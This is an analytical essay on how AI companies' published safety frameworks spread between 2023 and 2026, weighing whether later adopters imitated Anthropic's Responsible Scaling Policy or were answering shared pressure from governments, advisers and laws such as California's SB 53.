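# Distinguishing imitation from convergent response in the spread of AI safety practices

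## The practices, the adoption record and the possible explanations

AI safety practices are steps that developers take to keep their AI models from causing serious harm, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release, giving outside evaluators access, guarding the model against theft, and publishing rules for when to stop. Within a few years, several of these practices went from being used by one company to being used by most large developers. Social scientists call this kind of spread diffusion. It is hard to explain after the fact because organisations with the same practices may have copied one another or adopted them independently.

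Published safety frameworks are the best-documented case. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published one in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. The other eleven may have been influenced by Anthropic, but governments were also asking all of these companies for something similar, and a small circle of experts was advising several of them. If Anthropic's example led the others to publish, its policy affected much more than its own models, but if they would have published anyway, Anthropic was mostly just the first to do so.

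### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its models for severe risks and applying safeguards based on the results. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of a good framework as an "if-then" relationship. The company picks a measurable sign of danger and commits in advance to the level of protection that must be in place once a model shows that sign. If it cannot reach that level, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

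OpenAI and Anthropic set nearly the same threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, and resemblances like this need explaining. Under OpenAI's rule, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers a model that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons.

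In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could run elsewhere). Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. The dangers they mention most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

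The frameworks share an outline but differ considerably. Cohere, which sells to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. No company has simply copied the best of its peers' provisions, since one that did so on every criterion would score 54%.

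Counting common elements also takes judgement. In its March 2025 edition, METR found accountability provisions in ten of the twelve companies' policies and conditions for halting development in seven. In the December edition, which covered the same companies, it found them in twelve and eight. Nvidia accounts for part of both increases, but METR lists no revised version of Nvidia's policy, so some of the apparent convergence between March and December probably reflects METR reading the same text differently.

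### Who adopted, and when

The one large event in the adoption record was the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks if they had not already done so. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) gives the deadline as the next summit, in France in early 2025. On 7 February 2025, days before that summit, British officials added more companies to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

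| Company | Seoul promise | First framework | Later version or present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 | v3.3 in May 2026, then v3.4 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | May 2024 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Naver | May 2024 | 2024 | |
| Magic | February 2025 | 2024 | |
| Meta | May 2024 | January–March 2025 | New framework, April 2026 |
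| G42 | May 2024 | January–March 2025 | |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | January–March 2025 | |
| Amazon | May 2024 | February 2025 | |
| Cohere | May 2024 | February 2025 | |
| xAI | May 2024 | February 2025 (draft) | Final version, August 2025 |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | January–March 2025 | |
| IBM | May 2024 | None | Summary of existing AI governance |
| Samsung | May 2024 | None for severe risks | Framework for on-device AI |
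| Mistral AI | May 2024 | None | Still none in June 2026 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | None | Still none in June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None | None in METR's list |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None | None in METR's list |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None | None in METR's list |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None | None in METR's list |

Three companies published frameworks in the first nine months and two more did so later in 2024. The other seven followed in quick succession around the French summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. That is right, but METR had already counted twelve in March, so the whole increase fell within about one quarter. Nvidia was last. An earlier copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists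 the other eleven and puts Nvidia among the companies that had not yet delivered. METR's count then stayed at twelve through December.

Magic published before it had made any commitments, so the Seoul commitment cannot have bound it to publish.

The number of signatories that broke their commitment depends on what counts as a framework. METR lists six companies without one and treats IBM and Samsung separately, because both published something, but not a policy for severe risks from advanced models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as falling short, which equals METR's six plus IBM and Samsung. Adoption dates also depend on the definition. xAI adopted a framework in February 2025 if a draft counts, and in August 2025 if it does not. Between those dates, as Stelling and colleagues note, xAI removed specific capability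 thresholds that the draft had contained.

The most recent broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. It covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had public frameworks. Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had none, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed the Seoul commitments.

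The later part of the record is harder to interpret because publishing is no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to submit one to regulators. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance document alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that publishes its first framework today may be doing so only to comply with the law.

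Companies have also begun to retreat from their safety commitments in parallel. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Any method used to explain how the promises spread should also apply to the withdrawals, and an early adopter that claims credit for the spread should expect questions about its role in the retreat.

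### Imitation, convergent response and shared source

Call the early adopter A and a later company B. An arrow means "causes".

**Imitation** occurs when a company adopts a practice, or adopts it sooner or in a different form, because another company has already adopted it. People at company B see company A's policy, and B acts differently as a result. They may do this without admiring the policy, for example because they worry about looking careless next to A or because A has already done the drafting.

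**Convergent response** occurs when companies adopt similar practices because they face the same pressure or problem, and would have done so without one another's example. Here a third factor, Z, influences both companies (Z → A and Z → B), and neither influences the other. Z could be a government request, a large customer's demands, or a technical fact, such as models becoming good enough at biology to alarm the people testing them. A may adopt the practice first only because it is smaller or felt the pressure earlier.

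With a **shared source**, an adviser, evaluator, author or employee who changes jobs gives the same idea to several companies (S → A and S → B, where S is the source). METR could be such a source, since it publishes example drafts and offers to help companies with their policies. So could SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their work. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, then graded it along with the other eleven.

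Convergent response and shared source have the same causal diagram, in which a factor outside both companies influences each of them. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor produces the pattern that A's influence on B would have produced. The two explanations are still worth separating because the companies receive different things from the outside factor. A government that wants a policy on severe risks gives a company a reason to write one and may leave the design open, while an adviser supplies the design.

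The difference between imitation and the forks can be put more exactly. Let *Y*(1) stand for what B did, given that A had adopted, and *Y*(0) for what B would have done had A not adopted, with everything outside A's influence left as it was. A's adoption affected B if

*Y*(1) ≠ *Y*(0).

Under a pure convergent response or a pure shared source, *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are equal. Only *Y*(1) ever happens, so *Y*(0) is a counterfactual, and every method for telling the explanations apart is ultimately a way of estimating *Y*(0).

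*Y* also has several parts, so imitation comes in degrees. A's example can change whether B adopts, when it adopts, and what it writes. Suppose that B published in February 2025 and would otherwise have published the same text in June. Then A's example only made B publish four months earlier. Suppose instead that a summit deadline fixed the date but B took its list of dangerous capabilities from A. Then A considerably affected what B wrote, but not whether or when B published. "Did B copy A?" has no single answer in either case, and many disagreements about who led whom probably arise because people are answering different parts of the question.

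Several causes can also act together. Government pressure may persuade a board that it needs some policy by spring, an adviser may supply the outline, and A's published text may supply the thresholds. Causes can also form a chain. If officials draw on A's policy when they write a promise or a law, and B then complies, the diagram is A → Z → B. Under this mediated influence, B's staff may never have opened A's document, but without A they would have faced a different demand or none. The Seoul promise could be a link in such a chain. When the governments announced it, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, welcomed it as a step towards wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". Her remark shows that OpenAI saw a resemblance between the promise and its own policy, but not that the officials who wrote the text had started from OpenAI's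 policy or Anthropic's.

### Galton's problem

The difficulty is older than AI. In an 1889 paper, the anthropologist Edward Tylor tabulated marriage customs among three to four hundred peoples and looked for customs that occurred together more often than chance would allow. He found, for instance, that where a husband went to live with his wife's family, he and his parents-in-law often had to avoid each other ceremonially. Tylor read such pairings as signs of cause and effect, and he counted each people as one more piece of evidence.

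In the discussion of the paper, the statistician Francis Galton objected that these peoples might not be independent of one another. If some of them got their customs from a common source, he said, they were "duplicate copies of the same original", and Tylor had counted one case many times. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

It applies directly to the twelve frameworks. Someone might argue that twelve companies, each with its own experts, have concluded that capability thresholds are a sensible way of managing risk, and that twelve separate judgements are good evidence. If eleven of them took the idea from the twelfth, there was one judgement. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a feel for the size of the loss. With *n* cases and an average correlation ρ between any two of them, the number of independent cases they are worth is

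*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For twelve companies, the effective sample size is 5.7 if the correlation is 0.1 and 1.8 if it is 0.5. These correlations are only illustrations, but they show that even a little borrowing between companies can shrink an already small sample.

Borrowing and common descent each undermined Tylor's count, so Galton did not need to tell them apart. The distinction does matter when deciding how much credit A deserves for B's policy. A contributed to that policy if B borrowed from A, but not if an adviser gave both of them the same draft.

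### Coercive, mimetic and normative similarity

In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field, such as hospitals, publishers or universities, become so similar, even when this does not obviously make them better at their work. They called the process institutional isomorphism and gave three sources for it.

Coercive similarity comes from society's expectations and from pressure by organisations that a company depends on, above all the state. Mimetic similarity comes from uncertainty, when managers who do not know what works model their organisation on one that looks successful or legitimate. Normative similarity comes from the professions, whose members share training and networks, move between the same employers, and bring the same idea of proper practice to each.

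Roughly, mimetic similarity is imitation, coercive similarity is a kind of convergent response, and normative similarity comes from shared sources. AI companies in 2023 met the conditions for all three, because governments had recently become interested, there was no settled method for measuring the risks, and the pool of specialists was small.

The translation is only rough, though. Convergent response is broader than coercion, since two companies can face the same technical problem and solve it the same way without outside pressure. Coercion can also involve imitation, as when the state requires what A already does. And DiMaggio and Powell list consulting firms and employees who change jobs among the carriers of *mimetic* similarity, because such people often bring one organisation's model to another. In the arrow notation above, an adviser (S) who takes A's policy to B is a link in a chain,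 A → S → B, and A deserves some of the credit. An adviser who worked out the idea first and gave it to both companies is the common cause in a fork, A ← S → B.

If an adviser worked with both companies, one also has to know where the adviser got the idea. METR says that it introduced the concept in 2023, before Anthropic became the first company to try it that September. If so, the idea passed from METR to Anthropic, at least initially, though later advice could still have carried Anthropic's wording and thresholds to other companies.

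## The case that later companies copied the early adopter

People who credit Anthropic with the spread of safety frameworks argue that other companies adopted them partly because Anthropic had, and that some would otherwise have done so later or not at all. METR may have had the idea first, but companies can more easily ignore a non-profit's proposal than a policy a competitor has already put into force.

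### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic makes this claim itself. In the February post that introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the original policy would start a "race to the top" by encouraging other companies to introduce similar policies. Over time, these might become a voluntary industry standard or inform new laws.

Anthropic later wrote that "Our RSP did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards," and said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so within a few months. The gap was three months for OpenAI but eight for Google DeepMind, which is longer than "a few months" suggests. Anthropic added that some companies had since built defences against bioweapons misuse that resembled its own, and that the principles behind its policy had helped to inform early AI rules.

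In the same post, Anthropic conceded that other hopes had failed. Its capability thresholds had not produced much agreement about how dangerous the models were, and governments had moved slowly. These admissions make the claim of success a little more believable, though they also helped Anthropic justify the changes it was announcing.

In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025), Anthropic hoped that the document would serve as a "prototype" for others and said that its approach to risk should be "exportable". Most of the other frameworks existed by then, so this passage is weak evidence of what Anthropic intended in 2023. Intention also matters little to the causal question, since a company can influence others without meaning to.

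Outside researchers have said much the same. Within weeks of the February post, Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that "many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's RSP". They did not name the companies or give evidence, but used the claim as a premise in arguing that others may also follow Anthropic when it loosens its rules. This suggests that people who study these documents closely find the claim uncontroversial. But if Williams and Freund inferred it from the order of publication and the resemblance between the texts, they were using the same evidence as Anthropic, and treating their statement as independent confirmation would repeat Tylor's mistake.

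### Why one company's policy might move another

Anthropic says little about how its example would have influenced its competitors. At least three mechanisms are plausible, and they differ in which companies would be expected to follow first.

One way an early adopter can influence later companies is by showing that a practice is affordable. Suppose company B will adopt a safeguard once its estimate of the cost falls below the benefit it expects. While nobody has tried the safeguard, B has to allow for problems such as months of lost engineering time or customers leaving because the system blocks harmless requests. Then company A adopts it and keeps releasing models. B lowers its estimate of the cost, and if it is now below the expected benefit, B adopts the safeguard too.

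On this account, the companies most like A should follow first, because they can learn the most about their own costs from A's. They should wait until A has run the practice for a while and then copy the parts that turned out to be cheap.

The best candidate for imitation is the defence against bioweapons misuse. Anthropic's threshold for such weapons triggers a set of stricter protections called the "ASL-3" standard. To meet this standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous content. It activated the standard in May 2025 and later reported that the cost to the company had been reasonable.

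Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives a fuller account of the work. Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Staff had to build the classifiers into the production systems and keep them cheap to run. They also had to deal with complaints about false alarms, rule on customers' requests for exemptions, and get partners that offer Claude on other platforms to run the same checks. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort. So another company studying Anthropic's experience would learn that the defence is feasible, but might not conclude that it is worth having.

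However, learning about costs cannot explain much of what happened in 2023. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic promised its ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic did not activate those protections until twenty months after the promise. By the time it published, OpenAI could have learned that a developer could make such a promise without obvious commercial damage, but not how much keeping it would cost.

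A second mechanism is competition for reputation, staff and customers. When A publishes a policy, B looks worse by comparison even though B has changed nothing. A researcher with offers from both companies, or a bank choosing between them as suppliers, can ask why only A has a policy. If enough people ask, B becomes worse off having no policy than writing one.

If competition drives the copying, the early adopter's closest rivals should follow first, and quickly, whatever they think of the policy. Companies that compete for different researchers and customers have less reason to follow. Followers should concentrate on what outsiders can see, and they may prefer to give their document its own name rather than acknowledge copying. OpenAI fits this well. It competes with Anthropic for the same researchers and many of the same customers, and it published quickly under a different name.

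Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, describes a related motive. He hoped that companies would try hard to meet their own published standards because falling short would be embarrassing. A rival's standard puts less pressure on a company, because the company can always reply that the rival chose the wrong one.

The remaining mechanism is the search for legitimacy under uncertainty, DiMaggio and Powell's mimetic similarity. A board member or a minister will eventually ask B's managers how they chose their approach to severe risks. "We do what the leading developers do" is easier to defend than "we made it up ourselves", so B takes the outline of a respected company's policy. Each new adopter makes this answer more convincing, so adoption speeds up.

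If later companies copied the early adopter, the first to follow should be those with little expertise of their own and a strong need for outside approval. They should copy the outline more faithfully than the demanding provisions. OpenAI fits poorly, since it had its own safety researchers and was at least as prominent as Anthropic. Cohere fits better. Its framework appeared in February 2025, after several others, and has a familiar outline but came last in Stelling and colleagues' scoring.

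Rivalry among the leading companies, followed by legitimacy-seeking among the others, would explain much of the adoption record, but not all of it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have plenty of expertise and compete for the same researchers, yet they took more than a year to publish. They then published around a summit deadline, which is another possible explanation.

### What OpenAI credits to its rivals

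Companies seldom write down where they got an idea. The best exception is version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI lists "updated frameworks from industry peers" among the things that informed the revision and names two of those peers in footnotes.

In the footnote on Anthropic, OpenAI writes that its adoption of two internal documents, Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP", and it links to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic uses a Capability Report to present test results and argue that a model is still far enough from a dangerous threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, or Anthropic cannot rule that out, it uses a Safeguards Report to argue that the required protections are in place. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make their decision based on these reports. OpenAI's Capability Report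 compiles test results, and its Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. Both go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership.

Anthropic introduced its pair in October 2024, six months before OpenAI introduced its own. The similar names and division of labour, together with the footnote, are good evidence that OpenAI borrowed something from Anthropic here.

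OpenAI may have copied less than the names suggest. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published the same day, OpenAI explains that its Capabilities Reports were formerly called the "Preparedness Scorecard". It therefore already had a version of one of the two documents and may have borrowed only a new name for it. The separate Safeguards Report is more likely to have come from Anthropic's example. OpenAI could also have chosen the careful word "parallels" either after copying Anthropic or after noticing a resemblance late in its own drafting.

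In the other footnote, OpenAI acknowledges Meta's influence more directly. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely when it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools that existed before advanced AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI writes that these five criteria "were informed in part by Meta's recent Frontier AI Framework", but does not specify which of them it owes to Meta.

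Meta published its framework more than a year after OpenAI published its first, so in this instance a late adopter influenced one of the earliest. This doesn't fit a simple account in which ideas spread only from Anthropic to other companies. Once several frameworks existed, each company could borrow from any of the others, not just from Anthropic, which had published first.

Meta and Anthropic are the only rivals whose frameworks OpenAI cites. It does not cite Google DeepMind's, which had been public for almost a year. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) treats the references to Meta and Anthropic as evidence that AI companies set standards for one another. That seems right for these provisions.

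Other companies give vaguer credits. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who introduced Google DeepMind's third framework, mention collaborations with experts across industry. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic acknowledges METR, government proposals and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If one company picks up an idea from another in such a conversation, the published texts may not show that it did.

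### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic have also written rules for responding to each other's conduct. Under these rules, each company explicitly takes a competitor's behaviour into account when deciding on its own safeguards.

Under OpenAI's rule, if the company can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly dangerous model without comparable protections, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

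Anthropic had a similar provision before OpenAI did. According to Williams and Freund, its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and the second version broadened this exception. By version 2.1, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. OpenAI later promised to remain safer than the competitor, but Anthropic had not.

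OpenAI may have taken the idea of an escape clause from Anthropic, but it cites no source for it. Karnofsky points out that METR's original 2023 proposal had already suggested such a clause for companies whose competitors rushed ahead, so both companies could have started from that proposal.

Readers could easily have missed that Anthropic's early policy depended partly on what other companies did. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic employees never described it to them that way. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the policy was more binding than it was. If the staff of other companies shared that impression, any company that imitated Anthropic in 2023 was copying a stricter policy than the one Anthropic had written.

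Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added a rule that works in the opposite direction, called "general upleveling". It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's protection reduces an important risk significantly better than Anthropic's own equivalent. If Anthropic could do the same at comparable or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match or exceed the competitor's performance. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

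A further commitment applies only to extremely capable models, such as those that could replace whole teams of top researchers. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay its own models until it can do so. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contained both commitments.

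The upleveling rule is Anthropic's written promise to imitate a competitor. If Anthropic ever acts on it, it will have changed its practices because of the competitor's example. The rule's cost condition also closely matches the affordability mechanism. Williams and Freund welcome the rule as support for a race to the top and want other companies to adopt it.

The 2026 rule could have little practical effect, because companies keep many of their safeguards confidential and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies. The rule also isn't evidence that any company copied another in 2023.

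The downward rule may be easier to trigger. Imagine that five careful developers all adopt OpenAI's version and a sixth releases a dangerous model with almost no protection. Each of the five could reason that the danger already exists and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to it, and then weaken them to just above the sixth company's level. Even if each judgement were reasonable on its own, the five relaxations together could add a good deal of risk.

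### Copying that lowers standards

Imitation can spread lax rules as readily as strict ones, because a company that judges good practice by what its peers do may also copy what they leave out.

Persuasion may be an example. OpenAI's first framework treated a model's power to persuade people as one of the main dangers to track. Version 2 dropped it, which made the framework weaker and more like those of other companies. The LessWrong critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that persuasion is now missing even from OpenAI's list of dangers for further research, and notes that the other companies' frameworks had never included it. Anthropic had written that it did not understand the risk well enough to make commitments about it.

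OpenAI's stated reason for dropping persuasion was that it did not fit the company's criteria for inclusion. Meta's framework had helped to shape those criteria. OpenAI might well have dropped the category without Meta's influence, though, since a company that wants to narrow its policy can usually find a principle that allows it.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological dangers as a main category and moved them to its research list. Anthropic removed them from its policy ten months later, and Williams and Freund note that it gave no explanation. If Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in 2023 is evidence that it influenced OpenAI, then this sequence is also evidence that OpenAI influenced Anthropic. The dates support both claims about equally, but only weakly.

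The larger test is version 3.0, in which Anthropic moved some of its former commitments into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding the new public reports that Anthropic offered in exchange. Karnofsky hopes that other companies will make similar changes, because he thinks the new design is better. All three treat copying as a real possibility.

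The mechanisms that could spread a strict policy could also spread a looser one. Anthropic has now said that the strongest protections it once had in mind may be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and its competitors can learn from this not to promise them. Competitors also look less lax once the company best known for strictness has loosened its policy, and they can cite its example if a regulator complains.

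### An interested witness

Anthropic is the main source for the claim that it influenced other companies, and it has a stake in the answer. It builds technology that it considers dangerous, so it has a reason to argue that its presence makes the rest of the industry safer. In February 2026 it was also replacing much of the old policy and had reason to show that the original had done some good. Its main evidence that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its example is that they published after it did.

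A more recent pair of documents shows why that evidence is weak. Anthropic had a Frontier Compliance Framework by February 2026, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. Anthropic wrote its framework to meet legal obligations, and OpenAI explains that its document describes how its practices align with California's law and the European code of practice. Each company therefore had sufficient reason to write such a document whatever the other did, even though the dates and titles alone suggest that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

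The footnotes in OpenAI's framework are better evidence. They concern particular provisions, and they come from the company that did the borrowing, which gains nothing obvious by crediting a competitor. They make it likely that OpenAI's 2025 text would have been different without Anthropic's and Meta's examples.

They do not explain why OpenAI first adopted a framework. By April 2025 it had had one for sixteen months, and people who revise a policy naturally read what others have written in the meantime. The decision to publish in December 2023 was separate, and Anthropic's was then the only company framework available to copy. In the introduction to that first version, OpenAI (2023) credited its own "practical experience with iterative deployment", meaning what it had learned from releasing models in stages. OpenAI also has an interest in how its decision is explained, since a company that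 wants to be seen as a leader has little reason to advertise that it followed someone else. Both accounts could be partly true, since experience may have given OpenAI much of the content while Anthropic's announcement made it publish sooner. An OpenAI draft from before 19 September 2023, when Anthropic's policy took effect, would make it much harder to argue that Anthropic's announcement had started the work.

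## The case that companies answered the same outside pressure

People who doubt that companies copied Anthropic point out that governments were asking all the large developers for much the same thing at the same time, and that the companies' models were becoming dangerous in the same ways. OpenAI, for example, was describing its Preparedness Framework to the British government by 26 October 2023, about two months before publishing it, in reply to a request that ministers had sent to several companies, including Anthropic (OpenAI 2023). On this view, the other frameworks would exist in much the same form even if Anthropic had never published its own.

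### What governments asked for

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies would have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who reported flaws. They would also label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on major new models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

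The text already listed several dangers that the safety frameworks would later track, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. It included no commitment to set capability thresholds or to say when a company would stop. Eight more companies joined on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined the following July.

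The British government was the first in this sequence to ask for something like a safety framework. In September 2023 its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to set out their policies in nine areas before a summit at Bletchley Park. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK Government, 2023) describes the areas. Six repeated promises that many of the companies had made in Washington. The other three were monitoring for misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling". Under the last of these, a company would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular protections at each one, and prepare to pause if the protections were not ready. Officials called the list a "potential menu" and stressed that they were not mandating anything.

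Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published answers by 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's collection also includes an answer from Inflection.

The Seoul promise of May 2024 combined the American and British requests. In the text the UK government released, the companies reaffirmed all eight of the White House practices. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below them. The companies could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, or by other factors such as where people would use it. The British government had asked companies only to outline their policies, but in Seoul they committed to publishing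 a framework.

Legal duties followed. The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its signatories write a safety framework and report on the models it covers. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these companies must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days. Each company sets its own thresholds and safeguards. The maximum fine is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it could apply to.

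New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. California generally allows 15 days.

| Step | Main demand | Asks for thresholds set in advance? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Eight safety, security and transparency practices | No | Voluntary |
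| UK request, September 2023 | Published policies in nine areas | Yes, in one area | Voluntary |
| Seoul promise, May 2024 | A framework for severe risks by February 2025 | Yes | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | A framework and reports on models | Yes | Voluntary to sign, backed by the AI Act |
| California's SB 53, in effect January 2026 | A published framework that the company follows | Yes, but the company chooses them | Law |
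| New York's RAISE Act, in effect January 2027 | A published safety protocol and incident reports | Broadly similar to California | Law |

The Seoul promise is the strongest candidate for a common cause of the early frameworks. All twelve companies that had published frameworks by March 2025 made it, although Magic did so only after publishing. Only eight of them had signed the White House commitments; Naver, Magic, G42 and xAI had not. The Seoul promise would also explain why the frameworks share an outline but differ so much in content, since it specified the outline and left the contents open. It cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both set their threshold for biological weapons at meaningful help to people with basic scientific training, because the Seoul text doesn't mention novices or biology.

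### Two frameworks for the same laws

The clearest convergent response is the pair of compliance documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for these laws. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document serves as the company's framework under California law and as the public summary of a separate framework under the European code.

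Both companies kept their voluntary policies alongside the new documents. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice, even where that differs from the law, and OpenAI gives its Preparedness Framework much the same role. Readers can therefore compare what each company writes when it chooses all the contents itself with what it writes when a legislature chooses some of them.

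The treatment of nuclear and radiological weapons is a good example of companies responding to the same law. OpenAI demoted these weapons to a research topic in its voluntary policy in April 2025. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes them, and they reappear in OpenAI's compliance framework, where the company explains that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings and concentrates its safeguards on biology and chemistry. Anthropic covered nuclear and radiological threats in its compliance framework in December and dropped them from its voluntary policy two months later. Copying would not easily explain why both companies reduced or dropped their coverage of these weapons in their voluntary policies but addressed them in the frameworks they wrote to comply with the law.

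OpenAI similarly brought back persuasion, which it had removed from the Preparedness Framework. Its compliance framework has a section on "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI calls exploratory. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover manipulation, so OpenAI probably added the section because of the European code. Anthropic's announcement, which is mainly about California, does not list manipulation among the risks it covers. OpenAI's compliance framework also uses California's figures for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

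The law explains less about the form and date of OpenAI's document. The committee's analysis mentions no duty to keep the legal framework separate from a company's own policy, and OpenAI published nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI may have taken the two-document arrangement from Anthropic, but a lawyer could easily have thought of it independently, because a company that must obey its published framework has good reason to put its more ambitious promises in a separate document.

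### Uneven answers to the same request

The effects of voluntary requests varied much more. The six companies that answered the British government in October 2023 had all received the same request, but OpenAI published a safety framework within two months and Google DeepMind took almost seven. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft took more than a year, and by then they had also made the Seoul promise. So the British request was not enough by itself to make a company write a framework, and something else must explain why OpenAI moved so quickly.

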